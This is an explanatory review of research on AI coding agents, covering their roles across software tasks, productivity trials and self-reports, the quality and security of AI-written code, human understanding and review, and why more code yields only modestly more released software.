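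The first Claude commit is always in some language, so counting it could have inflated the result, but the effect survived when the researchers excluded that commit's language. When they excluded every commit that named Claude, about two thirds of the rise in languages remained. They take this as evidence that the expansion goes beyond the agent's own output. But it also fits a simpler explanation, that developers begin a project in an unfamiliar language and install Claude Code to help with it. Some of the remaining commits may also be unlabeled agent work.

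Quispe and Xu acknowledge that developers choose when to adopt AI tools, and they do not claim to show cause and effect. They also measure output rather than learning, so a Python programmer who delivers a Rust program with an AI tool may still be unable to write Rust alone.

### Task by task

The table below sorts AI's usual role in each task into three kinds. AI works alone if people normally use the result without checking it. It works under direction if it does most of the task while a person sets the goal and judges the outcome. It advises if a person does the task or makes the decision with its help. AI doesn't usually work alone on any of the tasks. Documentation and small mechanical fixes come closest, but someone may have read a pull request carefully even if they changed nothing.

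The third column gives the number of developers in 2025 who called each task suitable and the number who called it unsuitable. The fourth gives the percentages of agent users in 2026 who would leave the task mainly to the person, share it equally or leave it mainly to the agent. A dash means there is no matching figure.

| Task | AI's usual role | Huang and colleagues: suitable / unsuitable | Ververs and colleagues: person / shared / agent (%) | Missing evidence |
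|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Advises | 2 / 15 (business logic) | 83 / 9 / 8 (what a task must achieve) | Conversations with customers, which leave no trace in a repository |
| Design | Advises | 13 / 23 | 54 / 31 / 15 (ideas in a plan) | How much of a finished design came from the agent |
| New code | Under direction | 27 / 2 | 15 / 19 / 66 | Private company projects |
| Tests | Under direction | 19 / 2 | – | Tests that arrive in the same commit as a feature |
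| Bug fixes | Under direction | 12 / 3 (simple), 12 / 8 (general) | 8 / 14 / 78 (mechanical fixes and clean-up) | How often agents fail on hard faults in daily work |
| Large rewrites and migrations | Under direction, in small steps | 1 / 4 (complex restructuring) | – | Counts of attempts and failures |
| Documentation | Under direction | 20 / 0 | – | Whether anyone checks the text |
| Review | Advises, or shares the work | 7 / 4 | 36 / 28 / 36 | Reading that leaves no comment |
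| Deployment | Set-up under direction; advises on the decision to ship | 3 / 8 | 22 / 17 / 61 (set-up), 86 / 8 / 6 (ready to ship) | Who starts and supervises each release |
| Incident repair | Unclear | – | – | Nearly everything |

The entry for migrations is based on very little evidence. One developer in the 2025 observations had used agents to move a program to React, a common library for building web pages, in three days instead of an estimated two weeks, and didn't think the team had caught any bugs since. The researchers suspect it went well because React is widely used and the work could build on earlier code. A survey respondent, by contrast, didn't use agents for changes that had to be coordinated across several codebases.

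The closest evidence on incident repair is the growth of operations work in Claude Code, but that category doesn't distinguish setting up a new server from repairing an online shop that has stopped taking orders.

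## How much faster does AI make an individual engineer?

Nobody has a reliable figure for how much the agents of late 2026 speed up an engineer. In randomised trials of earlier tools, the effect ranged from cutting task time by more than half to increasing it by 19%, depending on the tool, the task and how well the engineers knew the code. METR's latest trial on engineers' own projects found time savings of 4% and 18%, which are probably too low. In a METR survey from early 2026, technical workers estimated that AI made them about three times as fast, which is probably too high. They thought it had increased the value of their work by less, a factor of 1.4 to 2.

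### Early trials of autocomplete

In May and June 2022, just before Copilot's general release, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues ran a trial described in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023). They hired 95 freelance programmers and gave Copilot to 45 of them at random. Everyone had to write the same simple web server, which reads a request and returns the right page or error code. The server had to pass twelve tests that the programmers could see, and faster work paid more, from $20 to $160.

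Thirty-five people in each group finished the task, taking an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 minutes without it. That is 56% less time, or about 2.3 times as fast. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved ran from 21% to 89%, so the trial showed a gain but did not establish how large it was. Participants underestimated the benefit, estimating it at 35% on average.

The task, writing a basic web server, suited Copilot. METR's researchers later objected that such a server is unlike most software work and probably resembles many programs in the model's training data. Participants didn't have to clarify a request, fit code into an existing project or satisfy a reviewer. Three of the four researchers who ran the experiment worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot.

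Gains were smaller in later trials. Google gave its own engineers a set task, and those with AI were about 21% faster, according to *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024). In *Was LLMs beweisbar leisten, und wo die Belege aufhören*, a review of the evidence by a German team leader, Thomas (2026) points out that the average times were 96 minutes with AI and 114 without, and that the researchers called their confidence interval large.

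The largest trials took place during ordinary work. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Cui, Demirer and colleagues, combines three experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed manufacturer, with 4,867 developers in total. The companies designed and ran the experiments, according to MIT Sloan, and the researchers analysed the data. Developers who used Copilot completed 26% more tasks, measured in pull requests, and the less experienced gained most. The standard error is 10.3 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 6% to 46%. According to Thomas, the effect was clearly larger than its uncertainty only at Microsoft.

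*Dear Diary* (2024) was a three-week trial with about a hundred developers at a large software company. Thomas reports that it found no measurable change in the number of pull requests or the time spent, yet 84% of participants described positive changes in their daily work. The trial was too short and small to rule out a modest gain, but it shows that developers can feel a benefit that doesn't appear in the logs.

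### METR's trial of 2025

Counting pull requests can mislead, because a developer with AI might split the same work into more of them. METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* therefore timed tasks that developers had defined in advance.

METR recruited 16 developers of large public projects, who had worked on their project for five years on average. Each listed real issues that should take up to two hours and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each issue, with equal probability. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and they mostly used the editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported their working time, including any revisions after code review. METR paid them $150 an hour.

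They completed 246 issues, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer when it was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards, they still believed AI had saved them 20%. Outside experts had predicted even larger savings, with economists forecasting 39% and machine learning specialists 38%.

The developers misjudged the effect of AI, but they had a fair idea of which issues would take long. Their forecasts for individual issues correlated with the actual times at about 0.6.

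### Why did AI slow them down?

METR examined 21 possible causes. It found evidence for five, evidence against six, and mixed or no evidence for the other ten.

Several of the five causes concern knowledge of the project. The developers knew their code so well that AI could add little, and the slowdown was larger on the issues they knew best. The projects were also hard for the tools because they averaged over a million lines of code and had many unwritten conventions. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. The fifth cause is overoptimism, since people who expect a tool to save time will keep using it where it doesn't.

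The screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They were also idle slightly more often.

Inexperience with the tools may have slowed the developers down, since only 44% had tried Cursor before. METR saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours, and those with earlier Cursor experience slowed down by a similar amount. But such comparisons are weak with 16 people, and METR lists skill among the unresolved causes. The developers may also have traded speed for ease. Some found the work less effortful with AI, which might also explain why it felt faster. METR did find evidence against the idea that the models were out of date, that developers cheated, or that an unfamiliar editor held them back.

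METR warned against generalising from this setting and thought AI might well speed up small new projects or work on unfamiliar code. The choice of tasks may also have affected the result. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant explains that some tasks never entered the trial because they seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI.

### Why the follow-up gave no firm number

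METR began a second trial in August 2025, as coding agents were spreading. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they don't trust its result. The trial included 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and covered over 800 tasks in 143 projects. For the ten returning developers, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new recruits, tasks took 4% less time with AI, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

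Both intervals include the possibility of no effect. Even so, the estimate for the returning developers changed from tasks taking 19% longer with AI to taking 18% less time. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, wrongly describes the estimate as essentially unchanged, perhaps because of a missed minus sign.

The most serious problem was that keen AI users stayed out of the study. More developers than before refused to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made refusing easier. If the people who gain most from AI don't take part, the measured gain is smaller than the real one.

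Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part said they had left out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Leaving out such tasks also makes the measured gain too small. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each by hand and 6% less with AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. If the developer submits only the first nine, the trial measures a time saving of 6%. Over all ten tasks, AI cuts the total by about half, from 38 hours to about 19.

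Some developers also failed to finish tasks they were randomly assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the longest tasks, the remaining tasks in the group without AI were quicker on average, which again makes AI's benefit look smaller than it is.

The effect of parallel work is harder to predict. An engineer may start an agent on one task and turn to another while it runs, and the recorded time with AI can be too long or too short depending on how the engineer counts the wait. Comparing time alone also leaves out differences in quality. It understates the gain if a developer uses AI to add tests and documentation that they would otherwise skip, and overstates the gain if the code written with AI is worse.

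METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound, and that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. It calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of that change. The remedies it is considering include shorter and better-paid experiments, set tasks like those in the earliest trials, and assigning AI use by developer instead of by task. The last would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part.

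*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the published data to see how much the missing tasks might matter. The saving was 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The developer who gained most saved 25%. TFD then assumed that half of all tasks and developers were missing and that these resembled the most favourable ones in the data, which raised the overall saving to 20%. TFD presents this as a rough and deliberately high estimate, but it can't set an upper limit because the missing tasks may be unlike anything in the sample, as the 20-hour task was.

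### What 5,305 transcripts show

If engineers will no longer work without AI, researchers have to estimate how long the work would have taken without it. METR tried this in February 2026 with 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January. It used a language model to estimate, from a condensed version of each transcript, how long an experienced engineer would need to produce the successful parts by hand. METR measured the time actually spent by counting the ten-minute periods in which the person typed at least one message.

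Dividing the first time by the second gave speed-ups from about 1.5 to 13, depending on the person. The study treats these as a soft upper bound. In most of the 34 cases that staff also estimated, the model's estimate of the time by hand was higher than theirs. The model's estimates also assumed a generic engineer, while staff tend to work on what they know best. When several staff estimated their own speed-up for a few days, every estimate was below the calculated one.

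The person with the highest speed-up ran at least 2.3 agents at once on average, compared with 1 to 1.5 for the others. This suggests that a trial where developers do one task at a time may miss some of the gain, though it doesn't prove that parallel agents cause it.

The transcripts also leave out everything done without Claude Code. Suppose someone codes for four hours with a speed-up of 4 and then spends four hours in meetings. Without AI, the coding would have taken 16 hours and the meetings four, so the eight-hour day contains 20 hours of work, an overall speed-up of 2.5. But without AI, they would probably not have spent 16 hours on that code. In a small sample from one staff member, work they wouldn't have done at all without AI made up about 47% of the estimated time everything would have taken by hand.

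### Speed and value

When AI makes some tasks cheaper, people do more of them, so the answer depends on which tasks go into the comparison. METR (2026) illustrates this with an engineer who writes documents and pull requests. AI makes pull requests five times as fast to write and doesn't affect documents. In a 40-hour week, with half the time for each, the numbers are:

| | Without AI | With AI |
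|---|---|---|
| Hours per document | 1 | 1 |
| Hours per pull request | 5 | 1 |
| Documents a week | 20 | 20 |
| Pull requests a week | 4 | 20 |

The engineer's new week of work would have taken 20 + 100 = 120 hours without AI, so the speed-up on new tasks is 3x. The old week of work would take 20 + 4 = 24 hours with AI, so the speed-up on old tasks is 1.67x.

The gain in value depends on how useful the extra pull requests are. METR assumes that value equals √(documents × pull requests), so each extra pull request adds less than the one before unless the number of documents also grows. Under this assumption, value rises from √80 (about 8.9) to √400 (20), so an engineer who truthfully reports a threefold speed-up is producing about 2.24 times as much value.

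Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, give the general version. Let *t*⁰ and *t*¹ be the time each task takes without and with AI, and *x*⁰ and *x*¹ how many of each the person does in the two cases. Adding up over all tasks:

speed-up on old tasks = Σ*t*⁰*x*⁰ / Σ*t*¹*x*⁰

speed-up on new tasks = Σ*t*⁰*x*¹ / Σ*t*¹*x*¹

The gain in value lies between the two if people choose their tasks to produce the most value, doubling every output doubles the value, and people know how much time AI saves them. METR's 2025 trial gives reason to doubt the last condition. If people misjudge the time saved, the gain can fall outside this range.

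The gap is widest for work that nobody would do by hand, which METR calls "Cadillac tasks". In one of its examples, an academic spends four hours of a 40-hour week building a small website with AI, which would otherwise have taken 30 times as long. The other 36 hours are unchanged. The whole week's output would have taken 156 hours without AI, so the speed-up is 3.9, although the academic has gained only a website that had never seemed worth the effort. Similarly, one of the two economists behind *Formal Uplift* started making personal apps when Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one in a single attempt. Months of work had shrunk to minutes, but the economist had hardly made any such apps before, which suggests they weren't worth much.

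### How far can engineers' own estimates be trusted?

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about how AI affected the speed and value of their work. Of these, 87 were software engineers, and most of the rest were academics, researchers, founders and managers. The median reported speed-up was 3x, and the median reported gain in value was between 1.4x and 2x, depending on how METR worded the question. In one question about value, METR asked how many months respondents would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. In another, it asked how many copies of the respondent, all working without AI, the team would have to hire as a replacement.

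The theory predicts smaller value gains than speed gains, and METR was surprised that the difference wasn't larger. Respondents thought their value gain had been 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and expected 2.5 in March 2027. The March 2025 figure is a reason for caution, because that month falls within the period when METR's 16 developers believed they were faster but were actually slower. The respondents were different people doing different work, but the survey doesn't rule out that they made the same mistake.

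METR checked the highest claims, which came from seven people who had reported a value gain of at least 10 on two or more questions. Two of them had published work that METR could inspect, and it is confident that both had overstated their gain. It was suspicious of two others and lacked the information to judge two more. The seventh seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR suspected the gain was in quantity and not in value. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the 2025 trial.

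The sample is also unusual. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and half of all participants used Claude Code regularly. METR still thinks a typical value gain of around 2 is plausible.

Self-reports can't be corrected by subtracting a fixed amount. METR's developers overestimated AI's effect by about 40 percentage points, while the freelancers in Peng and colleagues' trial underestimated it. Most claims can't be checked at all. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), one developer reports finishing "a yearly project in 2 months from blueprint to production release", but could only guess that it would have taken a year without AI.

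### Newer experiments

No randomised trial seems to have tested professional engineers working on their own projects with the agents of late 2026. The newer experiments involve other people or narrower tasks.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web version of a noughts-and-crosses game, using either a coding agent or a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. Those with the agent finished faster and more accurately but understood their code less well. Because both groups had AI, the trial doesn't measure the gain over working without it. Both tools also used GPT-4.1, which was an old model by then.

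Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) is a much larger study, but of researchers instead of engineers. Anthropic offered 400 randomly chosen social scientists two months of free access to Claude Code. Over six months, they began 14% more empirical projects than the control group but did not submit or post more papers, though six months is a short time in which to produce one. In the control group, 35% used AI for data analysis, compared with 42% of those with free access, so the trial measures the effect of being offered Claude Code more than the effect of using AI. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), which did not use random assignment, similarly finds that coding productivity rose at 718 firms but software output did not rise to match.

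Agents can still slow people down in specialised fields. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), developers at a company completed 4 of 21 tasks with an agent over two days and 14 of 21 without one. On the second day, only the developer with the most AI experience finished a task with the agent, and the most experienced robotics engineer finished none. The group was tiny, and the comparison may not have been randomised.

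More trials might not produce one agreed estimate of the speedup, because researchers measure different things. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes in the studies they reviewed, and a typical study used five of them.

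## Is AI-written code good enough, and who checks it?

AI-written code usually works, and the best evidence from inside a company shows no rise in the share of changes that engineers later undo. But the code is often insecure when nobody mentions security, it may be harder to maintain, and people understand it less well than code they write themselves. AI tools now also do much of the reviewing. They catch many faults that people miss, but they can't enforce unwritten rules.

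### Four meanings of quality

The accountant's spreadsheet works if the right orders appear in the right columns. Engineers check this with tests, and researchers also count reverts, which undo earlier changes. The feature is secure if an attacker can't misuse it. Researchers measure this by running known attacks against the program or tracing published security flaws back to the code that caused them.

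Code is maintainable if other engineers can change it later without great effort. The usual measure is static analysis, in which a program checks the code without running it, flags suspicious patterns and scores how complex the logic is. An engineer understands the code if they can explain what each part does and why. Researchers test this by asking them to explain it.

Code can pass one of these checks and fail another. The shop's insecure download page worked perfectly for the accountant.

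### The company that ordered twice as many pull requests

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a goal of doubling their merged pull requests within twelve months by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The paper links a rise of about 1.5 times to individual developers' use of AI. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at the same time, so the study can't show how much of it AI caused.

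The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a much larger study of public projects, likewise found that developers revert Claude Code's commits 32% less often than human ones.

However, a low revert rate is weak evidence of quality, because someone has to notice a fault and decide that undoing the change is the best fix. The shop's engineers would probably fix the comma with a new pull request, and they wouldn't revert the insecure download page until somebody found the hole. Fast growth in the number of changes also lowers the rate, because today's reverts often undo older changes, made when there were fewer changes to revert. He and colleagues therefore rule out only a sudden drop in quality.

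Reviewing changed far more than the revert rate did. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times and the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from 19% to 84%. Human reviewers commented on 39% of pull requests before and 21% afterwards, and approved about half without commenting throughout. Given the growth in volume, these figures imply that the number of pull requests with a human comment rose by about two thirds, while the number without one roughly quadrupled.

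This company had unlimited AI budgets and a public target, so others may not have gone as far. In public AI research projects, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that pull requests with traces of AI were typically about eight percentage points less likely to get a human review. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests a few heavy users caused it.

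### Warnings and complexity in open-source projects

*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) reports that in classic studies, about 75% of review comments concerned maintainability, such as naming and structure, rather than functional faults. If people read less of the code, maintainability problems will probably build up first.

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) provides the best evidence on this. It matches public projects that had at least ten agent pull requests with similar projects that had not adopted agents, and follows both groups month by month. It dates adoption from a project's first agent pull request, which was mostly in the spring and summer of 2025. The agent was the first visible AI tool in 401 projects, while another 117 already used an AI code editor.

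| Change after adopting agents | Agent was the first AI tool | Project already used an AI editor |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% | +3% (not significant) |
| Lines added | +77% | −6% (not significant) |
| Static-analysis warnings | +18% | +19% (not significant) |
| Complexity | +35% | +43% |

Agents sped up only the projects that were new to AI, but code complexity rose both in those projects and in ones that had already used AI. The earlier adopters had no lasting increase in output, so they seem to have ended up with more complex code and little gain in speed. The amount of duplicated code barely changed.

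In the second group, complexity was already higher than expected two months before the first agent pull request, so agents may not be responsible for all of the increase. Complexity scores also only approximate the effort of changing code. A controlled experiment by Borg and colleagues, which He and colleagues cite, measured that effort more directly by having other developers build on code written with AI help, and found no loss of maintainability. But the experiment tested AI assistants rather than agents, and most of the agents in the open-source study predate the more reliable models of November 2025.

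### How secure is AI-written code?

The gap between code that works and code that is good enough is widest in security. For *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) started from 150 real vulnerabilities. They removed the faulty code from each project and asked an agent to rewrite it at three scales, from a single function to a large part of the program. The instructions described what the code should do but never mentioned security. Hidden tests then checked whether the code worked and replayed the attack.

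Six leading models produced working code for 74% to 91% of the 450 tasks. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, produced working, secure code for only 25%. In one task, Kimi K3 had to rebuild a feature that imports files. It wrote 33 checks of its own and passed all 14 hidden functional tests, but failed all four security tests because it used a setting that treats the contents of any uploaded file as safe.

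Models did best where security is part of careful programming, such as checking that data fits into the memory set aside for it. Their code was secure in 34% of those attempts. For flaws that expose private information, the figure was below 1%, because preventing them depends on a policy that the instructions never state, such as who may download the shop's order file.

Asking for secure code helps, but not enough. When the prompt included one sentence requesting code free of plausible vulnerabilities, GPT-5.6 Sol's share of working and secure solutions rose from 25% to 46%. Two other models improved by 16 to 17 points, and a fourth hardly improved. Information exposure remained one of the weakest categories.

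Every task in the benchmark covers a place where the original code was already vulnerable, and the researchers favoured the hardest cases, so the result doesn't mean that three quarters of all AI-written code is insecure. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that in an older benchmark, BaxBench, attacks succeeded against about half of the working programs. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) points out that such benchmarks rarely include people doing the same tasks. Without that comparison, they can't show whether AI is worse than a human programmer.

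Agents also copy security flaws from the surrounding code. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, gave agents two versions of each of 20 tasks from real projects. The versions differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. The share of secure solutions was 35 percentage points lower when that code was insecure. The difference was only about three points when agents built a separate web application next to insecure ones.

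There is less evidence from software in use. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* had traced 78 published vulnerabilities to AI-written code by late March 2026, after scanning 46,831 security notices. InfoSecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* gives monthly counts of six in January, 15 in February and at least 35 in March. The total is certainly too low, because much AI-written code carries no label, and the rise partly reflects wider use of AI. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examined agents' pull requests that people accepted or rejected without comment and found that 98.5% left the number of vulnerabilities in the project unchanged.

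### What the students understood

Balepur and colleagues tested understanding directly in *(Im)Paired Programming*, the trial in which 54 students built a small game faster and more accurately with an agent than with a chatbot that left them to write most of the code. The students had up to 50 minutes to build the game, and then each answered 12 unannounced questions about their own program. They couldn't see their code, apart from short extracts in some of the questions.

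| Question about the student's own program | Correct with agent | Correct with chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names does it contain? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this part changed? | 74% | 75% |

Guessing would give 50% on the second question, so the agent users did little better than guessing at recognising their own code. Part of the gap between the two groups is memory, since people remember what they have typed. Memory explains less of the gap on the third question, where the students were shown the code and asked about its purpose. The two groups did equally well on the last question.

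The students then had 20 minutes to add features, such as a reset button, with only the chatbot to help. Both groups did about equally well. Starting with better programs raised the agent users' scores by an estimated 18 percentage points, but their weaker understanding lowered those scores by about 20.

Careful reviewing seemed to help. Agent users who approved changes file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for those who let changes through automatically. Even the careful reviewers scored below the chatbot group's average of about 84%. The two agent subgroups had only six or seven students each, and the effect may differ in size for engineers at work.

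### Can people supervise work they no longer do?

A reviewer is most useful when they find what the agent and the tests both missed. That takes skill and knowledge of the project, which engineers have mostly gained by writing and debugging code. If they delegate that work to agents, they may slowly lose the ability to check code, and new engineers may never acquire it. In a passage that *Vibe Coding* quotes, Anthropic itself warns that productivity gains "may come at the cost of skills necessary to validate AI-written code".

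*Agents That Teach* (2026) describes a controlled study in which developers who used AI scored 17% lower on a later comprehension test than those who didn't, and those who delegated all the coding lost the most. But participants who asked AI to explain concepts scored above 65%, according to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026).

Good results can also hide the loss. Among the agent users Balepur and colleagues studied, novices built programs as accurate as those of more skilled students but understood their programs less well. A manager who saw only the programs couldn't have told who was able to supervise an agent.

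These experiments last hours and mostly test people who are learning something or have just met the code, so they don't show that experienced engineers lose their skills over several years of using agents. But the usual ways of passing on knowledge show signs of weakening. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more in July and August 2026. Of those who answered the question, 62% said reviewing felt less like mentoring than before AI, and 19% disagreed. One interviewee said of mentoring through review, "I'm just a pass through back to these LLMs." Code authors who can't explain their own changes had become more common according to 49% of respondents and less common according to 26%.

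### The case for AI reviewers

People can't read everything that agents write, and they were never very thorough reviewers. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* measures what AI adds to human review. Its 2026 benchmark contains equal numbers of bugs that human reviewers caught before a merge and bugs that were found only afterwards, so people score 50% by design. Claude Opus 5, limited to its five most important findings, caught 80% of the first kind and 64% of the second, or 72% overall. An older model, Opus 4.6, caught 48%. People and AI together would catch all of the first kind and 64% of the second, or 82% overall.

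The 64% matters most because people had already missed those bugs. The overall figures depend on the even split, which real projects won't have. The AI was also weaker on large industrial projects, which probably need the most help.

A model can also find faults in its own work when asked. Sun and colleagues had agents review the vulnerable code they had just written, and the agents identified the flaw in 70% of cases. A different model may catch more flaws, because models make different mistakes. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, at least one of the six models wrote a secure solution for 44% of tasks, compared with 25% for the best single model. But all six failed on the other 56%, so adding similar models as reviewers has limits.

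People also ignore many of the comments that AI reviewers produce. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) cites earlier research that found 60% to 70% of these comments remain unresolved. Even closing a comment thread as "resolved" doesn't prove that anyone has repaired the fault, according to *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026).

In Newman and colleagues' survey of engineers, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% said AI had lowered it. But 54% said AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 46% worried at least that often that they had relied on AI too much. Engineers who used AI for reviewing didn't find it easier to keep up with the volume than those who didn't, perhaps because the people with the most to review are the most likely to use it.

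### What is left for the person responsible

Organisations disagree about whether a person must still read the code. According to Newman and colleagues, the Debian project's guidelines require human review of every pull request, while the company StrongDM tells its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Most engineers fall between these two positions. In the survey, 71% said their code reviews had shifted towards bigger questions such as design and purpose, and 14% said they had not.

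That shift fits the evidence on what AI misses. An AI reviewer can spot a missing check on a customer's name, but it can't tell whether the file should contain addresses unless someone at the shop has decided. If the file leaks, the shop is responsible to its customers, whichever tool approved the change. So someone at the shop has to set the rules, decide which changes are risky enough for a person to read, and know the program well enough to judge a warning.

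Survey respondents most often said it helps when authors check their own changes before asking for a review and when reviewers are told what a change is meant to do. The shop could do the second simply by writing "only the accountant may download this file" in the original issue, where the agent and every reviewer will see it.

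## Why does much more code lead to only a little more software?

Writing code is one stage of making software, and people still do most of the work at the later stages. An agent can produce ten changes in an afternoon, but someone has to decide which are worth having, check them, fit them together and publish the result. In two large studies from 2026, little of the gain in code carried through to finished software. Among developers on GitHub, AI tools multiplied the amount of code by about 17 but the number of releases by only 1.3. At 718 companies, agents raised the amount of code by 30% with no clear rise in finished work.

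### From lines of code to releases

Demirer and colleagues tracked more than 100,000 GitHub developers, using public records and Microsoft's confidential data on Copilot use. They compared each adopter with a developer from one year earlier who had opened a pull request on the same date or in the same week and had made about as many commits in the preceding 11 weeks. They followed each pair for 30 weeks. The table shows the effect in the last ten weeks, after the burst of activity that tends to follow a new tool had subsided.

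| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | – | 1.3 times |

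The last column is a sum, so for lines of code, increases of 228%, 741% and 658% add up to a rise of 1,627%, to 17.3 times the starting level. The autocomplete figures come from people who adopted Copilot in 2022, and the agent figures from people who adopted agents in 2025, so nobody observed a single group of developers whose code grew 17-fold. The releases figure also leaves out autonomous agents, which can't publish releases. If their work helps people publish more often, the true total is above 1.3 times the starting level.

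These averages count every developer equally, so someone who goes from one commit a week to two adds as much to the result as someone who goes from 100 to 200. With interactive agents, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active quarter. The group's total output rose by less than the table suggests, because the most active developers produce most of it.

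The figures for releases are based on fewer people because Demirer and colleagues could calculate a percentage change only for developers who had published something in the 11 weeks before adoption, and most had not. Releases rose by 29% among people who adopted Claude Code, but by about 1% for Copilot's interactive agent and by almost nothing for Codex.

### Is the drop real?

To see how much of the effect comes from developers adopting tools at busy times, Demirer and colleagues repeated the analysis for two products without AI: GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, and Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. Adopters of both had a spike in activity that faded within about five weeks. In the long run, commits rose by 14% for GitHub Pro, which could easily be chance, and by 23% for Docker. Docker probably does help developers, so the researchers treat 23% as the most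 that adoption at busy times could explain. Subtracting it from the 109% increase for interactive agents leaves 86%.

The same check is less reassuring at the two ends of the table. Lines of code rose by about 180% for both GitHub Pro and Docker, not far below the 228% for autocomplete, so much of autocomplete's apparent effect on lines may come from the method. Releases rose by 12% for Docker and 20% for interactive agents, so the agents' real effect on releases could be well under 20%. The agents' effect on lines of code is too large to explain in this way, so they still appear to increase code much more than releases.

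Other checks support the main result. Adopters and their matches followed similar trends before adoption. For autocomplete, the rise in commits is consistent with the 26% gain in completed tasks found in randomised trials at three companies. The effects also tracked the quality of the models, a pattern that busy periods at work are unlikely to explain. Among the first people to adopt Claude Code, the gain stabilised during the summer of 2025, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November. The first Copilot users in 2022, whose model did not change, saw no such rise.

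Agents also tend to write wordier code, which inflates the line count without adding anything useful. But wordiness can't explain why commits rose so much more than releases. The same decline from stage to stage appears with autocomplete, even though the programmer accepts or rejects each suggestion.

Lines of code probably overstate the growth in software, but the number of releases may understate it. A team that publishes a new version every two weeks will show no increase in releases, even if each version contains twice as many improvements as before.

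### More apps, but no more use

If developers produce more, it should eventually show up in the shops where people get their software. Demirer and colleagues counted new programs in four of them:

- **Apple's App Store** received 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 by April 2026.
- **Google Play** had fallen from over 120,000 a month in mid-2020 to about 42,000 in January 2025. It then recovered to about 60,000.
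- **The Chrome Web Store**, which offers additions to Google's browser, went from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 in 2026. Growth began in 2024, before coding agents were common.
- **SourceForge**, an older site for desktop programs, saw no acceleration.

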